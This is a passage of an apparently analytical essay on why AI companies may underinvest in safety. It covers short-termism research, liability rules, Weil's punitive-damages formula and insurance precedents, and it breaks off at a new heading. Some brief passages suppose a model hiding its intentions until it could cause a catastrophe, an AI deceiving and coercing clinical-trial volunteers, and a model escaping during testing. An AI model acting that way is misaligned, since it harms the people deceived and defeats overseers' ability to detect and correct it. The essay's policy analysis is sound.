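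Trials registered between 1973 and 2011 follow the same pattern. Nearly 12,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to other organs, about 10% of whom survive five years. Just over 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long, and only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Budish and colleagues checked whether early cancers might simply offer fewer scientific openings by looking at blood cancers, where regulators accept a quicker measure of success than survival, such as white blood cell count. Trials for the less deadly blood cancers therefore need not take longer, and companies did not neglect them. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes a matching pattern in survival rates. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers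 the gains were mostly among the deadliest.

Long delays discouraged both public and private research, but they discouraged private research significantly more. This difference is better evidence of a failure than the preference for short trials itself, since a government would also prefer quick results to slow ones. The researchers estimate that long delays led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion, among Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone.

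Impatience is one possible cause, and the patent system is the other. An American patent lasts 20 years and usually starts when a company discovers a drug, long before the company can sell it. If the trial started on the day of the patent application, an 18-year trial would leave two years of protected sales and a three-year trial would leave 17, so even a perfectly patient company would choose the shorter trial. Budish and colleagues cannot tell how much each cause contributes. Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* calls the registry they used a non-random subset of all cancer trials. That makes the raw counts less reliable, but it would explain the contrast with blood cancers only if the registry missed different kinds of trial for different cancers.

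The evidence from blood cancers also shows that an early, trusted measure of success can correct the neglect without making anyone more patient. AI developers have no equally trusted early measure of whether a model will cause a catastrophe years later.

### Voters who reward relief

Governments could make up for companies' neglect, but elections can discourage politicians from preparing for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with records of natural disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage, so governments that spend to win votes spend far too little on preparation.

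Impatience alone is unlikely to explain neglect this large. Even if the whole $15 saving from each dollar spent on preparation came ten years later, a government would still gain from preparing unless it discounted the future at more than 31% a year. Politicians probably neglect preparation because it wins them no votes. People can see a relief cheque, but when a flood does little damage, they have no obvious reason to thank anyone. A president who prepares may also leave office before the disaster comes.

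However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, concludes that the public is more interested in funding preparation than legislators tend to think. The two findings are compatible, because people can support preparation when asked about it and still forget it when they vote.

Of these studies, Healy and Malhotra's comes closest to the problem of AI catastrophes, because it concerns large, infrequent losses that fall on the public. But natural disasters happen often enough for officials to estimate what preparation is worth. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and voters have never experienced one.

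### Patient directors on an impatient board

A group can reverse its plans even if none of its members would. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv studied people who discount the future exponentially, which keeps each person's plans consistent over time, but who differ in how patient they are. As a hypothetical example, suppose a board gives equal weight to two directors with yearly discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and can have either 10 units of benefit in one year or 13.5 units in two years. Today the board prefers to wait, because it values the later benefit at about 7.2 units and the earlier one at 7. A year from now, it will value the later benefit at 9.45 units and the earlier one at 10, so it will take the earlier one.

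| Option | Value to the impatient director (0.5) | Value to the patient director (0.9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.5 in one year | 6.75 | 12.15 | 9.45 |
| 10 in one year | 5 | 9 | 7.0 |
| 13.5 in two years | 3.38 | 10.94 | 7.16 |

The board takes 10 now over 13.5 in a year. If both benefits are delayed by a year, it prefers to wait for the 13.5. But once that year has passed, the board faces the original choice and takes the 10. Neither director has changed their mind, since the impatient one always wanted the early benefit and the patient one always wanted to wait.

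The reversal happens because the impatient director cares very little about anything two years away, so the patient director's preference dominates distant plans. As the date approaches, the impatient director starts to care more, and the average shifts back toward that director's preference. To keep to its original plan, the board would have to raise the patient director's weight from 50% to about 64% after the first year.

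In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv proved that when a group's members differ in patience, any way of combining their preferences leads to inconsistent choices unless it ignores unanimous wishes or lets one member decide everything. In their laboratory experiments, published in 2014, about three-quarters of the people who chose for a group showed present bias in those choices, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

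An AI company's board might therefore sincerely approve three months of extra testing for next year's model and then cancel it when the model is ready. An outsider could easily mistake this reversal for the leader's weak will or bad faith. A binding rule can help such a board, as it helps a present-biased person, though the impatient director will oppose the rule from the start. The example also assumes that the board considers how strongly each director feels, because a simple vote between these two would always tie.

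### The case against stock-market short-termism

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, and Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, think critics have greatly exaggerated the problem of corporate short-termism. In *Missing the Target* (2022), Roe points out that American companies have increased their R&D spending relative to the size of the economy, when short-termism should have reduced it. Corporate spending on buildings and equipment has weakened in the United States, but it has also weakened in rich countries where the stock market has less influence. Investors have also given their highest valuations to technology companies such as Amazon, which made little profit for years.

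Critics were already accusing American companies of short-termism around 1980. *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (Kaplan, 2018) argues that if those critics had been right, decades of neglected investment should have damaged profits by now, but American corporate profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Kaplan also looks at venture capital, which funds young companies that take years to become profitable. If listed companies were ignoring good long-term projects, venture capitalists should have found them and earned exceptional returns, but typical funds raised since about 2000 have not done so.

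These figures are strong evidence against the idea that investors won't pay for distant profits, but they don't show that companies invest as much as society needs. In two versions of Terry's model, pressure to meet forecasts leaves the public worse off. In one, it disciplines managers whose interests conflict with the shareholders' and raises a company's value by about 1%, but it also reduces R&D. Because R&D benefits competitors and customers as well as the company that pays for it, the whole economy grows more slowly. In the other version, described on VoxEU, the pressure lowers company value by 1%, reduces economic growth by about 0.1% a year and leaves American consumers about $50 billion a year worse off.

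Total R&D can also rise while its quality or direction gets worse. Asker and colleagues cite research by Bernstein, who found that companies produce as many patents after going public as before, but that other inventors cite the later patents less. Cancer research likewise grew for decades while companies neglected prevention. The evidence for short-termism does not extend to the largest technology companies, so the sceptics have the stronger case there. Smaller listed companies, however, probably do sacrifice some worthwhile investment to meet their forecasts.

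### Patience for gains, neglect of harms

Investors in frontier AI are willing to wait for profits. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic's flotation filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure. That is about five times the $81 billion that the flotation raised. People who buy shares in a company with such commitments are betting on revenue that may take years to arrive. The leases may still create short-term pressure, because the payments will fall due whether or not the next model has passed its safety tests.

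Shareholders do not need to be patient to value distant profits. Someone who plans to sell next month will still pay for profits expected in ten years if the next buyer will pay for them too. The share price therefore lets people profit today from distant gains. But it reflects distant harm only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it, and limited liability caps that amount.

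Most research on short-termism does not address this difference, because it is about whether companies neglect their own future profits. In the first four studies below, the later loss falls mainly on the company's owners and investors.

| Study | Who mainly bears the later loss | Main explanation | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Shareholders | Fear of missing forecasts | Executives are choosing the lesser evil |
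| Edmans and colleagues | Shareholders | Executives' gains from selling shares | Cuts to wasteful projects |
| Asker and colleagues | Shareholders | Pressure from the share price | Private owners invest too much |
| Haldane and Davies | Investors and companies seeking capital | Steady excess discounting | Risks missing from the model |
| Budish and colleagues | Patients | Impatience and patent rules, in unknown proportions | Differences in scientific opportunity |
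| Healy and Malhotra | The public | Votes for relief but not for preparation | Voters cannot easily see preparation |

None of the six studies demonstrates present bias in the strict sense, because none observed people reversing their plans. Jackson and Yariv's experiments do, but in choices made for a group, where differences in patience alone can produce it. The field studies of executives and voters mostly show people responding to distorted incentives. Those distortions concern how a company treats its owners, so a company could remove them and still endanger the public.

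The studies also provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. The executives in the first two gave up modest amounts of value in ordinary quarters, and nobody knows whether people who postpone a project to meet a forecast would also accept a small chance of killing thousands. Maintenance is the item in Graham and colleagues' survey that most resembles safety work, but the question combined it with research and advertising. The cancer study covers long enough delays, but it concerns failing to produce a benefit, whereas a lab leader who releases a dangerous model increases the risk of harm.

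Even a perfectly patient AI company would have reasons to spend too little on safety. Trout points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to others. A company that pays for a better way of detecting deception in models also makes its competitors' products safer, and it can't charge them for the method if it publishes it.

The hypothetical release example suggests that harm to others is a larger part of the problem than the leader's impatience. Lowering the leader's discount rate from 15% to 3% triples the present value of the expected loss, while making the leader bear 2% of the whole harm multiplies it by about 18. Neither change alone makes the leader hold back, but the two together do, so a remedy that ignored the ten-year delay would fail in this case.

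## Making the company pay for harm

Tort law lets people sue for injuries that do not come from a broken contract. It can make a company pay for harm to strangers who had no say in its decisions. A court awards damages only after someone gets hurt, but a leader who expects a lawsuit has a reason to be careful beforehand. The strength of that reason depends mainly on what the victims must prove and how much the company can pay.

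### Care under negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, victims must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. On the usual economic reading, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals.

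*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer whose model has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of damage if the developer takes no precautions. A basic safety programme costing $10 million lowers that chance to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million to 0.1%.

If the developer can pay any damages in full, strict liability makes it add the expected damages to the cost of each programme. The comprehensive programme then costs $400 million in total and the advanced one $1.05 billion, so the developer chooses the comprehensive one. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts regard the comprehensive programme as reasonable care, because a developer that adopts it owes nothing even if the disaster happens.

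The remaining 0.1% risk has an expected cost of $200 million, which falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. Suppose the model would earn $300 million before safety costs. Under negligence, the developer makes $100 million after those costs and releases the model. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $100 million and holds it back. Holding it back is also better for society if the $300 million represents the model's whole benefit.

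Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence law misses the most important decisions. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that when a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects that courts likewise won't consider whether building or releasing a model was worth the risk.

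Ramakrishnan replies that judges have sometimes found it negligent to carry out an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would excuse the release of a dangerous model on the grounds that nobody knew how to make it safe. This reply works well against a leader who knew of the danger, as in the release example. It is weaker when no available test would have revealed the danger, because the victims then cannot point to a careless choice.

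### When the claim is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

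x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a company with assets smaller than the harm it might cause minimises x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm given that spending, and y is its assets. It takes too little care because it ignores any harm beyond what it can lose, and the shortfall grows as its assets shrink relative to the harm.

Negligence works better, because a company that meets the required standard is not liable. Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer has assets of only $5 billion and courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The last three columns show the cost of each programme plus the damages the developer expects to pay.

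| Safety programme (hypothetical, $ million) | Cost | Remaining risk | Strict liability, able to pay in full | Strict liability, $5 billion of assets | Negligence, $5 billion of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

With $5 billion of assets, the developer chooses the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence. Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his view that negligence would also give it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. If courts required that programme, compliance would cost $200 million, while the basic programme and its expected damages would still cost only $60 million. Compliance would become cheaper only if the developer had about $30 billion of assets.

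In the release example, victims with a $10 trillion claim against a company worth $550 billion would recover at most 5.5 cents on the dollar. The leader's expected loss of $110 million already assumes that the victims win and take everything the company has. A negligence rule does not help either, because a leader who finished the tests to escape liability would give up $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $110 million.

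### Weil's charge for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. A company would pay after a near miss, an accident small enough for it to compensate the victims in court but which shows that a much larger one was possible. The court would award compensation plus punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' loss and usually serve to punish or deter. Weil would base the punitive damages on the uninsurable risk the company took, meaning the expected harm from disasters too large for it or any insurer to pay for.

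His main example, from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Their compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive a further $20 million.

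Under Weil's plan, courts or legislatures would also treat the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would bring strict liability. Courts would not require a company to have foreseen exactly how its model would cause harm, as long as it could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Legislatures would let relatives claim damages for the value of a dead person's life to that person, which almost no American state allows. Weil told AXRP that under the present rules, taken literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He would also make developers buy insurance, and he suggests that part of the punitive damages could go to someone other than the victims.

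Existing law stands in the way of the punitive damages. American courts generally require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the clinical-trial example is 200 times the compensation. Weil considers strict liability a modest step for courts but thinks they are unlikely to change the rules on punitive damages, so he looks to legislatures for that. He concedes that when legislatures have changed tort law, they have mostly made suing harder.

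### Working the formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one victim receives:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected uninsurable harm at the time of training or release, C_P is the victim's own compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions reduce the uninsurable risk relative to the victim's kind of injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P over all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, each victim receives one hundredth of the compensation, and all the injuries are of one kind, which gives $20 million each.

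However, the formula is ambiguous about C_T. Weil defines it as expected harm but later treats it as the harm the system has actually done, and the clinical-trial example uses actual harm. The two definitions give very different damages when a near miss is unlikely. Suppose the release in the hypothetical example has a 5% chance of causing a near miss with $1 billion of compensable harm. If C_T is the expected compensable harm, it is $50 million, one twentieth of the actual harm, so the punitive damages are 20 times N. N is $100 billion (1% of $10 trillion), so the damages are $2 trillion. If C_T is the actual harm, they are $100 billion.

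Weil wants companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Only the $2 trillion award achieves this, because a 5% chance of paying $2 trillion is an expected cost of $100 billion, whereas a 5% chance of paying $100 billion is only $5 billion.

But a company worth $550 billion cannot pay $2 trillion. It fails, and the leader loses a stake worth $11 billion. If a near miss would come before any catastrophe, a 5% chance of this raises the leader's expected loss from $110 million to about $550 million. If the near miss and the catastrophe never occur together, the expected loss is $660 million. In both cases the leader still does better by releasing the model and gaining $1 billion.

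The proposal brings the loss much closer in time. For a leader who discounts at 15%, the expected loss from a near miss within months of release is about twenty times the $27 million expected loss from the distant catastrophe.

The next table leaves out the catastrophe itself, which adds at most $110 million to the leader's expected loss.

| Chance of a near miss (all figures hypothetical) | Award if C_T is expected harm | Leader's expected loss | Leader's expected loss if the award is always $100 billion |
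|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 trillion | $0.55 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 20% | $500 billion | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 40% | $250 billion | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |

When C_T is the expected harm, the leader holds back the model once the chance of a near miss exceeds about 9%. Above about 18%, the company can pay the whole award, and the leader bears 2% of the $100 billion risk. With a fixed award of $100 billion, the leader releases the model in every row.

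### Near misses that never come

A company could respond by preventing the accidents that reveal a danger without reducing the danger itself. It might train a model not to commit small frauds but leave unchanged whatever would lead the model to attempt something far worse. Weil told AXRP that this worries him, and his formula offers some protection against it. If the company halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the uninsurable risk as it was, the award doubles, so the expected payment stays the same.

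That protection fails when the company cannot pay. In the release example, reducing the chance of a near miss from 5% to 1% raises the nominal award to $10 trillion but cuts the leader's expected loss from the award from $550 million to $110 million. The ratio E_P/E_A does not solve this problem. It gives more weight to the accidents most closely connected with catastrophe, but if every kind of accident has the same weak connection, the ratio is 1 and the award is no larger.

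Near misses could also be rare without any effort by the company, since a model capable of causing a catastrophe might be able to hide its intentions until it could succeed. Weil replies that a dangerous model may give itself away early because it has narrow goals, does not mind getting caught, or tries to gain control and fails. He also points out that companies are deterred by the expectation of a near miss, so a company that takes enough care may never have one. But he accepts that developers who are confident they will avoid near misses will take too much risk, and that other policies would have to deal with them.

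### Proving the cause and estimating the risk

Victims may not know which model harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Under negligence, victims must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented their injury. If a company skipped a month of testing, victims have to show that the extra month would have revealed the fault and led the company to fix it or delay the release.

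Weil favours strict liability partly because it removes that last requirement. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can manage without strict liability, because they have relaxed the rules of proof when enforcing them fully would defeat a whole class of deserving claims, as in asbestos lawsuits. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

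Neither approach helps a victim who cannot identify the model. This difficulty could even reward a company for taking the dangerous step of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Publication leaves far less evidence than running the model on the company's own servers, where the company can keep records of how people use it. Ramakrishnan notes that a court can treat careless publication as negligence, while strict liability gives the company no such reason to choose the safer method.

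Weil's plan also requires juries to put a dollar value on a catastrophe that did not happen. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that courts have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Weil answers that random errors matter little if juries are right on average, because a company planning a release responds to the average award. But this is true only if the company can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $500 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $250 billion or $750 billion. A company worth $550 billion pays either $250 billion or everything it has, an average of $400 billion, so the high awards do not make up for the low ones.

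Weil's better answer is that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict their rules should be. They have to make it before an accident has revealed anything about how the model fails. A jury has that evidence, though it must estimate the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen at the time of release.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that internal test results may help victims prove that a model caused their injury and that the company knew of the risk, which makes punitive damages more likely. Strict liability would not remove the incentive to avoid testing, because the results could still help victims prove causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or let companies use such work as evidence of reasonable care.

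### Useful releases and the case for regulation

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others but doesn't reward it for benefits to others. In the release example, a company that had to pay for all the expected harm would hold back the release even if extra benefits to users made it worthwhile for society.

Weil would subsidise useful AI development so that strict liability does not discourage it. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a company handles a particular risky request. If a user asks for code that is probably for a harmless purpose but could help a criminal, a subsidised company facing strict liability still has a strong reason to refuse. Under a negligence rule, courts can take the benefits into account. This objection is most serious when a company can reduce the danger only by giving up the product. In the release example, the company can finish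 the tests, so many of the benefits would be delayed, not lost.

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI, and then support the regulation. They point out that a large enough disaster would cause more damage than any company can pay for, that cases take years and usually settle without setting a precedent, and that some harms, such as interference in elections, do not give individuals a clear claim. Companies that underestimate the danger will go ahead despite the threat of damages. But courts can adapt to new technology case by case, industry may find many courts harder to influence than one agency, and the prospect of damages makes breaking a safety rule more expensive.

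Weil wants to rely mainly on liability because nobody knows what rules would make very capable AI safe. A regulator can require established precautions, but a company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to invent better ones or to wait until they exist. Weil would have legislatures announce the liability rules in advance, so that companies need not wait for test cases, and require insurance, so that a more cautious party, the insurer, has a say in the decision.

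Weil accepts that tort law cannot reach every harm. If one company publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a competitor then rushes out a dangerous model in response, no court would hold the first company responsible. The release example also supports the position of van der Merwe and colleagues on the largest harms, since even Weil's punitive damages stop the leader only if the chance of a near miss is above about 9%.

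### The law in December 2026

Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. State courts have not clearly settled whether software is a product, in which case the rules for defective products would apply. Those rules are nominally stricter than negligence, but victims who claim a design was defective usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, and that test resembles negligence. Courts have also been reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability.

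The first major lawsuits over general-purpose models concern harm to individuals. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If a jury accepted such an allegation, a rushed launch like the one in the release example would count as evidence against the company.

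California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risk by requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not give victims a new right to sue. Another California law, AB 316, stops a company from using the defense that its AI acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles.

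*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would go further and make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would help victims of a $5 billion disaster, which a large company can pay for, but in the release example the company could still pay no more than it is worth.

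Bills introduced in the Rhode Island General Assembly in 2025 would make developers liable for harm to people who were not using the AI. They exempted harm that a user caused deliberately or negligently, so they would not cover a terrorist's attack. Legislators introduced another bill on injuries from AI, *H 8052* (2026), the following February.

A federal law could override, or pre-empt, state rules of this kind. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself override state tort law, but Congress can. Weil therefore wants any federal safety law to include a savings clause stating that victims can still sue under state law.

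The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data caused by a defective product, without proving negligence. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not cap a company's total liability, so it can cover catastrophic harm. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive provides for compensation, not punitive damages.

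The European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability directive in 2025. The directive would have helped people sue over harm caused by the fault or omission of an AI developer, provider or user, as Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms?* describes.

### Shields from liability

Some American proposals would protect developers from liability. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage, almost the same threshold as in the Future of Life Institute's bill. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), SB 3444 would shield a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, and OpenAI supported it. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds that some state bills would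 make developers and the businesses using their models jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow approved risk-management practices.

Ball proposes limiting the liability of AI developers that meet private safety standards. A government commission would license private bodies to set the standards and inspect developers every year. A developer certified by one of these bodies would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If a private body was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient inspector.

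Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network, whose providers do not pay for their customers' crimes. He fears that one bad ruling could hold back the American industry as it competes with China. He notes that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. But his shield would not cover a model that escaped during testing and defrauded people, because no customer would have misused it.

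Suppose the catastrophe in the release example came from terrorists who misused the model. A certified company would owe the victims nothing, so its leader would lose only through the disaster's damage to the business. Ball's plan would then depend on whether the inspectors had insisted on finishing the tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional shields reduce the incentive to do more than the standards require, which is a serious weakness while AI safety methods are still developing.

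### Fines compared with the release

A company can be fined before any harm occurs, which avoids the ten-year delay, but the maximum fines are small compared with the gains from a major release. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company in the release example had a turnover of $50 billion a year, its maximum fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion.

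| Law (hypothetical company) | Largest payment | Leader's 2% share |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $20,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $60,000 |
| AI Act | $1.5 billion | $30 million |
| Damages after a catastrophe | $550 billion | $11 billion |

The leader gains $1 billion from the release, so even if the largest fine under the AI Act were certain, it would not change the decision. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it, which could be a bigger threat to a company that earns much of its revenue there. In the United States, breaking a safety law can hurt a company more through a later lawsuit than through the fine, because courts often treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence.

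## Insurance, posted funds and shared liability

An insurance premium, like a fine, can be charged before anyone gets hurt, and an insurer can raise it as the danger grows. A leader would then pay now for a catastrophe that may come years later. But insurers also cover part of the loss, which can make their customers less careful, and no insurer could cover $10 trillion in harm.

### Turning a distant loss into a cost today

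A fair premium equals the chance of a claim multiplied by the payment. A company with a 1% chance of a $2 billion claim should therefore pay $20 million, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. If the company halves the risk and the insurer can verify this, the premium falls to $10 million. The company saves that money this year, even if no accident would ever have happened.

This works less well when the harm comes late. Liability policies usually cover one year at a time. In the release example, the catastrophe would come ten years after release, so an insurer selling one year's cover on release day would have no reason to charge for it. The premium would affect the decision only if the company had to buy ten years' cover at once. Trout describes how insurers have struggled with long delays. People exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought costly lawsuits decades later,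 when a higher premium could no longer change what the companies had done. An underwriter, the employee who sets a policy's terms, may underprice such a risk because a successor will handle the claims.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when they know someone else will pay. Suppose the company in the release example caused a smaller accident costing $50 billion. Without insurance, the leader's 2% share of the loss would be $1 billion. With full cover, the leader would lose only a share of the premium. Insurers try to reduce moral hazard by making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting their work, requiring precautions and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's terms.

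### When insurers reduce harm

Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance leaves the public safer than liability alone would. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from its wider use, though he says the company did not fund the research.

His framework starts with how far an industry falls short of sensible care, because insurers can do little to improve companies that are already careful. Customers soon abandon a chatbot that keeps making mistakes, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it. They have much less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers. Competition and optimism make this neglect worse, so insurers have the most room to help prevent this kind of accident.

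Whether insurers help prevent harm depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the amount of competition. Insurers work harder on a few large policies than on many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. A mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers, gains directly from preventing their losses. An insurer with no competitors can pay for safety research without a rival taking the benefit. Clear, strict liability also helps, because when the rules leave room for argument, an insurer may find it cheaper to help customers escape blame than to prevent harm.

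The evidence broadly fits this account. In the studies Trout reviews, pollution insurance reduced rare, severe accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but either had little effect on frequent small releases or made them worse. He also cites Judson Boomhower's research on drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety where owners could otherwise escape liability through bankruptcy. He does not estimate how large the effect would be for AI companies.

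### What nuclear insurers did

Trout takes his closest precedent from American nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act makes reactor owners pay for accidents through layers of funding, but limits how much they can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that owners must also give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

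| Source of compensation for one accident | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Payments collected after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| 5% surcharge on those payments | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Damage above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

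Reactor owners contribute to the shared layer only after an accident has used up the site's own insurance. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The site's own insurance is cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a one-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of its cover.

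Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and no American accident has cost enough to draw on the shared layer. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar American accident involving three reactors. Critics call this cap a subsidy, while supporters say the system pays victims more quickly and reliably than ordinary lawsuits would.

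American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect the plants, and it adds a surcharge to the premium where they find problems. The insurers also seem to have estimated the risk more accurately than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual accidents that found the insurers' estimate was closer.

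However, Three Mile Island happened even though its owner had this insurance. The industry's strongest safety effort came afterwards, when owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer that requires its customers to belong to the institute. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by showing the board and the regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored. The regulator could also revoke a plant's licence, so the institute did not have to rely on peer pressure alone.

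### What cyber insurers did

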